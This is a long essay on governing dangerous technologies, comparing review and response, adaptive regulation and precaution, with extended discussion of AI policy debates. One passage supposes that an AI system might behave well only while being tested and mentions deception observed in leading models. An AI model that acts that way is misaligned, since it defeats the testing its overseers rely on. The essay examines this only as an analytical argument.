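# When a dangerous technology can be managed and when it should be halted: review and response, precaution, and weapons-type controls

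## Kinds of harm and kinds of control

Those who govern a potentially harmful technology have roughly three choices. They can let people use it and correct the damage as it appears, hold it back until they know more, or stop it. The right choice depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

Cars had been common on American roads for decades when, in the 1950s, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out that their exhaust was causing Los Angeles's smog. No single car made much difference. Regulators set emission limits and tightened them, and people kept driving while engineers made cars cleaner. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats this as the usual pattern in environmental regulation, in which polluting machines come first, rules follow, and growth roughly offsets the gains from clean-up.

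Suppose, by contrast, that someone worked out a simple recipe that would let one person with ordinary laboratory skills make a virus and start a pandemic. Once the recipe reached the internet, nobody could recall it. Even if almost every reader were harmless, one who was not would be enough to cause a pandemic. The first clear evidence of harm would be the outbreak itself, so under a policy of watching and adjusting, any adjustment would come too late.

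Most technologies lie somewhere between these two, and much of the argument is over which of them a given technology resembles more.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) entry *Hazard* defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. The definition excludes armed conflict, so it covers a virus that escapes from a laboratory but not the same virus used in war. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* explains that the damage also depends on who and what the hazard can reach (exposure) and how easily it can harm them (vulnerability).

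In everyday speech a risk is anything bad that might happen. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people decide under risk when they know the relevant probabilities, and under uncertainty when they do not know them or know them only in part. With known probabilities there is a standard sum to do:

expected harm = probability × severity

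An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 500 people causes half a death a year on average, and an official can compare that figure with the cost of preventing it.

Strictly speaking, only textbook cases such as fair dice meet the definition of risk, and nearly every real decision involves some uncertainty. If three safety valves each have one chance in 1,000 of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion. But nobody has measured whether the failures are independent. If the valves sit in the same factory hall, one fire can destroy all three, and the same careless maintenance crew can damage them all. The problem is worse for the pandemic recipe, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate how many people would use it.

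The term "irreversible harm" also needs narrowing, because every loss is in some sense permanent. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or restore it adequately. Smog clears when engines improve, although the deaths it caused are permanent, whereas an extinct species does not come back. Sunstein argues that it often makes sense to pay a premium to keep things as they are while new information comes in, because doing so preserves option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

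A dual-use technology can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. A study of how a virus becomes able to spread may help people who design vaccines, but it may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Rules that restrict the technology itself remove its benefits along with its harms, while rules that restrict its use require monitoring a large number of scattered people. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the history of firearms regulation as an example of both problems.

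Diffuse harm, such as pollution from vehicle exhaust, is the sum of many small contributions from many users. Cutting most of the contributions removes most of the harm, even if some people cheat. Proliferation-type risk grows with the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, because any one of them could cause it alone. Stopping most of them may still leave the catastrophe quite likely.

### The range of measures

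Governments have options besides permitting or banning a technology. The table orders the options from mildest to strongest, by how much each restricts people who want to use the technology.

| Measure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | People use the technology and an authority collects reports of harm | Side effects of medicines already on sale |
| Liability | Whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards | Damages after an explosion at a chemical plant |
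| Standards | Makers must keep to a limit or a design rule | Exhaust limits for new cars |
| Pre-market testing | Makers must test a product before they sell it | Clinical trials of drugs |
| Licensing | Only approved people or sites may operate it, and they can lose the approval | Nuclear power stations |
| Restricted access | Suppliers keep materials, machines or knowledge from all but vetted users | Enriched uranium |
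| Moratorium | Everyone stops for a time, usually until someone has answered stated questions | Early gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s |
| Prohibition | Everyone stops, with no planned end | Chemical weapons |

Authorities usually combine several kinds of control, and air bags show why. Before car makers introduced air bags widely around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers reduced the injuries only by studying real accidents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Testing had kept the unexpected harm small enough to learn from, but monitoring was still necessary.

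Standards often include a margin for what tests miss. Engineers commonly build bridges to bear two or three times the heaviest load they predict. Food toxicologists traditionally set the permitted human dose, per kilogram of body weight, at one hundredth of the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals. Such margins give some protection against dangers whose probability nobody can estimate.

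Liability discourages harm through the threat of paying damages. That threat works on a car company, which has money and expects to stay in business, but it does little to deter someone who intends the harm or could never pay for it.

### What a halt can stop

A ban on a technology can cover research, production, release, possession or use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production and possession.

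European rules regulate the contained use of genetically modified organisms separately from their deliberate release into the environment. According to *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe*, this division suited the few applications that existed when legislators wrote it but is a poor fit for newer ones, such as an engineered biological sensor for arsenic.

Research is often the easiest stage to stop because public agencies pay for much of it and review proposals in advance, and the researchers tend to know one another. Biologists postponed early gene-splicing experiments while experts assessed the danger, then went ahead under tighter laboratory rules. The US government also paused funding for experiments that made lethal influenza viruses more transmissible. The gene-splicing work led to no catastrophe, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges that this may be because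 the experts judged the danger well or because everyone was lucky.

Stopping research can also mean stopping something harmless in itself. In 2011 British scientists planned to fly a tethered balloon a kilometre up and spray a few dozen litres of water from a hose. Hardly anyone thought the spray dangerous. The argument was about where the test might lead, because it was part of a project on cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The researchers called it off, citing concerns about patents and about who would govern such a technology (Stilgoe, 2015, *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*).

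Starting a pandemic on purpose is already a crime, but the rare person who wants to use the pandemic recipe to do it is the least likely to care about the law. To do much good, a halt has to apply earlier, to the research, its publication, or access to the materials.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, gave the best-known argument against waiting to see which kind of harm a technology brings before choosing how to control it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that while a technology is new and easy to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, but by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". People call this the Collingridge dilemma.

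The first horn of the dilemma is that a new technology's effects are hard to predict. The technology keeps changing, and its effects depend on which products use it, how many people buy them and how those people change their habits. Even a clear improvement can have unexpected effects. For example, people with more fuel-efficient cars drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved.

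The second horn of the dilemma is a problem of power. Firms, jobs and other technologies grow up around a technology until it is entrenched and many people have reasons to defend it. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle". Energy planners who fear shortages assume high growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand rises and the forecast seems to have been right. Meanwhile, investing in a more decentralised supply or in saving energy looks like the riskier choice.

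The dilemma does not hold in every case. Industrial countries have brought many pollutants under control after the fact, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives reasons. Regulators can often foresee the harm from a new engine without understanding much about the machine, because the gases it emits are familiar. A newly discovered way of causing harm predicts delay and conflict better than the novelty of the technology does. Examples include smog and the destruction of the ozone layer by chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons.

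Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, but its safety record makes it an awkward example. The 1986 disaster at Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and some 4,000 early deaths from cancer were projected among the roughly five million people who received lower doses. The same article compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 from pollution by coal-fired power stations. It attributes the nuclear record to a small number of sites, competent operators, several layers of protection and near-universal agreement that the danger is serious. Hardly any of these conditions would hold for a recipe that anyone could copy. A few decades may also be too short to judge nuclear power, because its worst accidents are rare, and the article counts nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons as unsolved problems.

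Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late". Much modern research has a practical purpose from the outset, so people can argue about the purpose before anyone has seen the effects. This seems right, and it matters for the pandemic recipe, where the dilemma's first horn, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects early, has rather little force. People can know what the recipe could do without seeing it used, but they can't know whether anyone would use it.

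### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised expecting mistakes and preferring technologies and decisions that leave room to correct them, a quality he called corrigibility. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the rest of his work, and they explain what his advice involves.

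Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, so that nobody depends on a single one. He also advised keeping down the control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he would choose the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if it fails. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up not much worse off than if they had chosen correctly. Many small power plants do better on these tests than a few very large ones, though they lose some economies of scale. The warning signs of an inflexible technology are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. Collingridge found them in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

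Correction also takes somebody with the power to act. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) open to change, gives the example of a hospital oversight committee with the authority to suspend a system. The committee cannot easily use that authority because the hospital has no safe way to run the service without the system. This is a current problem for AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many AI risks have come to light only after wide deployment.

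Liebert and Schmidt suspect that Collingridge's criteria, taken seriously, could stop new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling also argue that problems such as climate change may need large and rapid changes, which are hard to reconcile with a preference for small steps.

Collingridge held that people should avoid decisions they cannot take step by step. For cars, that supports going ahead, watching for problems and correcting them. Publishing the pandemic recipe is a single step that cannot be undone, so the same principle is a reason not to publish it. Someone can therefore accept everything Collingridge wrote about correcting mistakes and still want a halt if the mistake could not be corrected.

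Later writers disagree about how to apply this. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) prefers introducing a technology gradually and learning from what happens to trying to foresee its effects, because even careful forecasts miss some of them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules that authorities revise as they learn, but separate strategies for outcomes that are very unlikely and extremely large.

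These arguments have produced four main positions. Supporters of review and response would let a technology proceed, watch for harm and correct it as it appears. Supporters of precaution would act against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm, and some would make developers first show that a technology is safe. Others want weapons-type controls, borrowed from the handling of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: restricted materials, declarations, inspection, export denial and penalties. Advocates of prohibition hold that some things are too dangerous for anyone to develop or possess, however carefully, and that a halt on them should have no planned end.

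## The case for review and response

Two groups defend different versions of review and response. One trusts trial and error. It would let people use a new technology, expect some mistakes, and put public effort into helping society recover from them. The other would regulate early, while officials still know little, and plan from the start to change the rules.

### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

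Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared two strategies, which he defined in the chapter "Anticipation Versus Resilience". Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. His example was a drug industry inventive enough to make new medicines for new diseases.

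Prevention protects people only against the dangers they predicted. A sea wall makes a town safer from floods but doesn't help in an earthquake, whereas spare money, good hospitals and practised rescue crews help in both. Wildavsky thought people could always imagine many more dangers than would turn out to be real, and could not tell in advance which ones would. A society that tried to prevent them all would put most of its effort into dangers that never became real, and would have less left when something else went wrong.

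*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, sets out the premises behind review and response. Some uncertainty always remains. The same things produce both safety and harm, so a vaccine that protects millions may injure a few. And a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice. For instance, restaurants close every week, and a city's diners are probably better off for it. Wildavsky acknowledged that the rule works only if one part's failure does not cause the others to fail, and Short adds that in large, tightly connected systems it often does cause them to fail.

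Wildavsky concluded that policy should aim at "net benefit" rather than "no harm". He called the demand that people solve the problems a technology will cause before they introduce it "trial without error". He objected that people mostly discover those problems by using the technology. While they wait, the older dangers it might have reduced go on doing harm.

Some of Wildavsky's evidence came from ecology and natural disasters, as *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, recounts. The ecologist C. S. Holling had found that populations in harsh, changeable climates coped better with extremes than populations in mild, steady ones. Wildavsky also compared a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one a year later in Managua, Nicaragua, which killed thousands. He attributed the difference to wealth, because a rich society has more to spare when things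 go wrong. Wealth is surely part of the explanation, but Californians had also spent some of it on buildings that could withstand shaking. Their building codes had required this for decades, which is a form of anticipation.

Wildavsky applied the same reasoning to the law of damages. Courts used to make people pay for harm they had caused through carelessness, and he liked this because it responded to actual injuries, case by case. He thought American courts had spoiled it by holding companies liable without proof of carelessness. To protect themselves from lawsuits, companies then kept useful products off the market and doctors ordered needless tests. In reply, Short argues that the older law often treated injured people callously, and that neither version has done much to deter companies from causing injuries that take years to show.

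Wildavsky thought anticipation was the better strategy when the authorities know what danger is coming, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and will act on that knowledge. These conditions seem too strict. The building codes in Los Angeles were worth having even though nobody knew when the earthquake would come.

*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had described another exception ten years earlier. When a situation is so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The pandemic recipe fits this description, but it does not meet the conditions Wildavsky set in 1988, because nobody could say when anyone would use it. Anyone who accepts Wildavsky's argument has to choose between the two tests, and the earlier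 one seems the better guide to catastrophes.

Short accepted that long-term safety requires some risk, but he thought Wildavsky overstated the point. Many hazards that look new are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, often through public health monitoring that governments set up in advance. Wildavsky also added up benefits and harms across a whole society, which does little for the people harmed by somebody else's experiment. And he assumed that companies learn from their mistakes, although companies and governments have often hidden theirs. Such concealment is a problem for every kind of review and response, because people cannot correct a harm they do not know about.

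### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure in transhumanism (the movement to improve human beings through technology), turned similar ideas into a rule for making decisions. In 2004 he proposed this rule, the proactionary principle, as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He complained that under the precautionary principle, decision-makers count the harm a new technology might do but ignore the harm of going without it. He wanted them to count both, to treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones, and to keep any restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. He also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction.

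Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, adapted the principle in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He advised people to try to foresee a technology's effects without relying on the forecast, and to keep assessing the technology for as long as anyone uses it. They should rank its risks alongside natural ones and correct harm quickly. If it still does harm, they should look for a better use for it before considering a ban.

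Kelly's example was the insecticide DDT. Farmers sprayed enormous quantities of it over cotton fields and did great damage to wildlife, but small amounts on the inside walls of houses protect people from malaria. He thought it sensible to move DDT from the fields to the houses. Governments have done roughly this, but through a ban. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 outlaws DDT except for controlling insects that carry disease. Redirecting a technology may therefore require banning some of its uses. The good and bad uses must also be distinct enough for officials to permit one without the other, as they were for DDT. Officials can't do this with the pandemic recipe, because anyone who has copied it can use it for whatever they like.

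### AI as normal technology

The most influential recent version of the resilience argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and expect its effects on society to arrive over decades, slowly enough for institutions to adjust. They think this is the most typical of the possible outcomes, but do not claim to be certain of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

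In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but a hospital or a factory still has to reorganise its work around it. Factory owners took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. Their figures on AI use date from 2024 and are no longer a good guide, but this part of the argument does not depend on them.

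One of their examples shows why they put so much weight on experience. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting that doctors already suspected an infection. Because the problem came to light only when hospitals used the tool, patients bore the harm from its errors.

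Slow adoption gives little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use AI without having to reorganise a large institution such as a hospital. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences at the places where attackers do their damage. When somebody asks an AI model to write a persuasive email, the request looks the same whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, so a model that refused every suspicious request would be useless to many honest people. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

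They are also sceptical about catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes a disaster by pursuing something its developers and users did not intend. They call this risk speculative because its true level may be zero and research could show whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They do not consider the risk of nuclear war speculative in this sense, because no measurement will reveal whether a war is coming. They add that companies would try an AI system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and would notice if it took its instructions absurdly literally.

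That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a system might behave well only while people are testing it. They would then learn little from giving it a series of increasingly important tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings, but that protects people only to the extent that someone can interpret what the developers find.

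They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to use in a cost-benefit analysis of policy. An insurer can work out the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no such record for AI, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they look for policies that would do some good, or at least no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

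This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to resilience, a strategy they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), who recommended it for technologies whose risks nobody can predict. Resilience takes a lot of work before anything goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and more expertise in government. They expect people who disagree about the future of AI to support all of these measures.

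They concede some of their other proposals are a gamble. They favour releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because this spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from controlling everything. They admit it would also make a superintelligent system harder to contain if one ever appeared. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a change of course could affect only later releases.

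### Extraordinary measures

Derek Thompson, an American journalist, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI and jobs but thinks they are too relaxed about danger. He cites cyberattacks and biological weapons, and worries that AI could quickly become dangerous in many other fields. Every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to foresee from earlier ones, but Thompson thinks AI is a special case because it develops abilities that even its makers did not expect. He concludes that AI is an abnormal technology and may justify "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on how to govern AI under extreme uncertainty, supports his premise that developers may at first not know what their systems can do.

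Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had not said which restrictions he wanted, so they offered their own account of what makes a measure extraordinary. Such a measure tends to be precautionary, restricting people for harm they might cause rather than harm anyone has shown. It also tends to burden people who are not responsible for the harm, as when a government restricts a company because criminals might misuse its product, and to bypass the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure need not have all three features, but the more it has, and the better the alternatives, the stronger the justification it needs.

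These marks are a better guide to the burden a measure imposes than to whether it is wise. Drug regulators take a precautionary approach by keeping medicines off the market until companies have tested them, and few people object. Pharmacists in the United States have to record who buys certain cold medicines, because criminals use the medicines to make methamphetamine. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such cases by treating the distinction as a matter of degree. They describe voluntary testing of AI models before release as fairly mild, and American export controls on advanced chips as modest.

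They worry more about where such measures lead. If AI abilities spread within months, as they expect, a government that wants to keep dangerous ones out of the wrong hands will have to restrict open-weight models, then license new releases, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. They ask people who favour extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop, which is a fair request that Thompson had not met. One of their examples of creeping control, the US government's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, is less convincing because nobody was trying to stop a dangerous release. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when the company sought limits on military and surveillance uses of its models.

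Earlier scares give some support to the case for review and response. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against knowingly helping someone commit a crime by sharing such instructions. The government also tried to restrict encryption software but later dropped most of the restrictions. Americans have tolerated the risks of both decisions. But a bomb kills only the people near it, so tolerance of bomb-making instructions is poor evidence that society could tolerate instructions for starting a pandemic.

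Their main evidence that resilience works comes from computer security. Malicious programs called worms spread from machine to machine over the internet and did billions of dollars of damage. Security improved without governments restricting computers, as companies paid outsiders to report flaws, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, and users got better at installing fixes.

Defenders also learned to use the attackers' methods. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, and it finds far more flaws than a person could. Anyone can download one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fuzzers have helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems and can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. They see AI that finds flaws as a continuation of this trend.

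They acknowledge that the change was painful. For a time, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and earlier government action might have prevented some of the damage. They also expect attackers with AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies in real danger, because many of them are already badly defended. The history therefore shows only that society recovered from attacks that cost a great deal of money but left most people and institutions able to repair their machines and carry on.

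Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biology, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures would help against biological attacks with or without AI. But a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers would restrict companies that have done nothing wrong, to prevent an attack that may never happen. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, such a law is at least somewhat extraordinary, and it looks much like the control of materials for weapons. Both sides want to restrict something, but they disagree about whether to restrict the AI model or the biological supplies.

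Governments have done little about resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame the way government works, particularly in the United States. A programme to protect every hospital and power grid needs new laws, money, cooperation between agencies, and action by thousands of local bodies, and any of these can hold it up. An order to a few AI companies needs only the president's signature. Such an order is also more satisfying morally, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

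This seems right, but it is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal. It is unfair to compare resilience as it should be with restrictions as they are. If Congress will not pay to protect hospitals, advice to rely on protected hospitals makes nobody safer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions will eventually fail, perhaps because somebody finds a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, and that a society that had relied on them would then be unprepared. That is a good reason to invest in resilience whatever else a government does, but a weak reason to refuse a restriction that would hold for a few months while resilience is being built. They accept that restricted access may help in the short run.

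### Regulating early and revising

Supporters of adaptive regulation share the suspicion of forecasts but do not want to wait for harm before writing rules. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, define it as a process that lets regulators learn and change policy over time by collecting and analysing data. When the regulator plans this in advance, the process is a loop:

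1. The regulator makes a provisional rule on the evidence available.
2. Somebody monitors what happens under it.
3. When harm appears, investigators work out what caused it.
4. A trigger, such as an accident or a date in the calendar, starts a review.
5. The regulator keeps, changes or drops the rule, and the monitoring continues.

The American stock market is a good example, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention briefly. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that pause all trading when the overall market falls too far. Nobody knew exactly where to set the thresholds, and regulators changed them in the following years.

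In the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The existing circuit breakers did not halt trading because the market as a whole had not fallen far enough to trigger them.

Officials took nearly five months to reconstruct the afternoon from the exchanges' records of orders and trades. In their report, they put much of the blame on one very large automated sale and said high-speed trading programs had made matters worse by buying and reselling the same contracts among themselves. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash. Economists still disagree about how much they contributed.

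In June 2010, before the report came out, the regulator approved a trial rule covering the shares of several hundred large companies. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes. The trial had an end date, which forced regulators to decide whether to continue it. They extended it, applied it to more shares, and in 2013 began replacing it with limits on how far a price could move from its recent average. In August 2015 the new limits set off more than a thousand pauses in one day, and the exchanges adjusted them. The regulator made the system permanent in 2019.

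The rule could be improved before anyone had agreed on the cause, because a pause limits the damage from a sudden fall whatever set it off. The exchanges also undid part of the harm by cancelling thousands of the most absurd trades. Both made it safer to rely on review and response. A medical regulator, by contrast, can prevent further injuries by withdrawing a drug but cannot undo earlier ones.

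Attribution is often harder than it was here. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a car's brakes fail, engineers can examine the car, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. After years of argument, researchers still haven't settled whether social media causes various kinds of harm. A regulator facing such a dispute may have plenty of data and a review date but no agreed reason to change anything.

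The law professors Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener argued in September 2026 that adaptive regulation should be the default for new technologies. Their paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, names four features that make such technologies hard to regulate. Regulators start with little information. The technology keeps changing. It may have "tail" outcomes, which are very unlikely but enormous and can be benefits as well as disasters. People also react to the rules themselves, by getting around them or turning against them.

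Regulators can deal with limited information and constant change by regularly monitoring a technology and revising its rules. When people are likely to evade a rule, Rowell and Wiener recommend combining prevention with measures for living with the harm that still occurs. For extreme tail risks, they advise regulators to specify the outcome they fear and then look for strategies to address it. One such strategy is scenario planning, which helps people imagine a disaster before there are any signs of one. A planner might describe in detail several ways a catastrophe could unfold, then ask insurance underwriters to estimate the likelihood of each and the damage it would do. This could expose a missing safeguard, but it would not by itself settle whether to allow the technology.

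In practice, the loop tends to fail at revision. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that because agreement on a rule is hard to reach, institutions prefer to leave the rule alone even when new evidence suggests a change. Steven Wegener's *Evidence-First Regulation*, from the same series as Rowell and Wiener's paper, proposes that agencies write down a plan for learning and compare their original assumptions with the results at scheduled reviews. Those reviews would not be binding, however, so an agency could hold one and change nothing. An end date like the one on the 2010 trading rule is stronger, because the rule expires unless someone renews it.

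*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* makes a related criticism of the European Union's AI rules, comparing them to an immune system that can detect a problem but not respond to it. The paper recommends modular rules, which officials can replace one part at a time, and several triggers for review, so that they can still update the rules if they miss one signal.

The loop can also fail to start, because American agencies generally need a good deal of evidence before they can make a rule and so are inclined to wait when a technology is new. The longer they wait, the more entrenched the technology becomes, which is the problem Collingridge described. One possible remedy is to let agencies impose a short moratorium on a risky technology while they learn about it. Adaptive regulation can therefore include a halt, provided that agencies use the halt to learn.

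### Errors that nobody survives

The main objection to review and response is that nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. It also applies to lesser catastrophes, because the lessons may not justify the harm. The survivors of a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would learn a great deal from it, but what they learned would not make up for the deaths.

Wildavsky had a partial answer. He thought people could cite the smallest chance of irreversible disaster to forbid almost anything, including the medicines and inventions that would protect them from other disasters. He wanted people to explore the unknown in small doses, so that they would meet small dangers early and learn to avoid large ones. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written a few days later, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the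 accident had refuted him, writing that mistakes happen and that risk is part of life.

That reply was reasonable for Three Mile Island, which released little radiation and gave engineers a great deal to study. But it depends on being able to try the risk on a small scale first. Engineers can run a new reactor at low power before running it at full power, but nobody can test the publication of instructions for causing a pandemic by releasing them to a small part of the internet. In such cases, the exception Wildavsky made in 1978 applies, and the argument for trial and error supports anticipation instead.

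More's principle also allows for this, at least in theory, because it takes account of the size of a harm as well as its likelihood. Kelly's advice to correct harm quickly is less helpful because it assumes there will be time to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly deny that AI presents a choice of this kind. They expect a catastrophe to need several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it, and they think relying heavily on keeping AI in a few hands creates a single point of failure. If that control failed, perhaps because someone stole one company's model, an unprepared society would suffer more. This is a serious argument, but it depends on facts about AI. It would fail for any technology that let one person cause a catastrophe in a single step, and for AI if AI removed enough of the steps that now stand in an attacker's way.

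Adaptive regulators can try to learn from events that fall short of disaster. Airline pilots report near-collisions, and investigators study the reports before a collision happens. This method works well when large accidents have the same causes as small ones. It works less well against deliberate attacks, because someone planning a massacre does not usually produce harmless near misses first, and may change the plan after reading about the defences. Rowell and Wiener treat extreme risks separately, which in effect concedes that the ordinary cycle of review and response cannot handle them.

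## The case for precaution before proof

In 1898 a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. The cancers that asbestos causes take decades to appear, so people are still dying from dust they breathed long before the ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of how regulators used to disregard possible harms because nobody had proved their cause. The proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

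Supporters of precaution want governments to act earlier, on weaker evidence. They disagree about how weak the evidence can be and what governments should then do.

### From German law to the European Commission

The idea has a German name, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means providing for the future, and Germans also use the word for pension saving and medical check-ups. Precaution became the guiding principle of German environmental policy in the 1970s, partly because air pollution was damaging forests (Bobbert 2025). The Danish Environmental Protection Agency traces the first official mention to 1976, when Germany declared that environmental policy meant more than warding off imminent dangers and repairing damage.

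Under German law, the operator of a large plant must take precautions against pollution, chiefly by installing up-to-date equipment, even if no one can show that the plant is hurting people. According to the environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough to justify precautions, and whoever is causing the risk then has to refute them. In 1983 the government ordered large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke, while scientists were still arguing about what was making the country's trees sick.

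Governments around the North Sea adopted the precautionary principle in 1987 and soon strengthened its wording, as the annex to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) shows. Ministers first agreed that precaution "may require" limits on the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they undertook to prevent damage from persistent, toxic substances even when no scientific evidence proved a link.

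The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the UN's 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection of the environment. This is weaker than it sounds. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out that a government could comply without taking any precautions, as long as it gave a reason other than scientific uncertainty, such as a lack of money.

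In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much more demanding statement. Under this statement, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The statement does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

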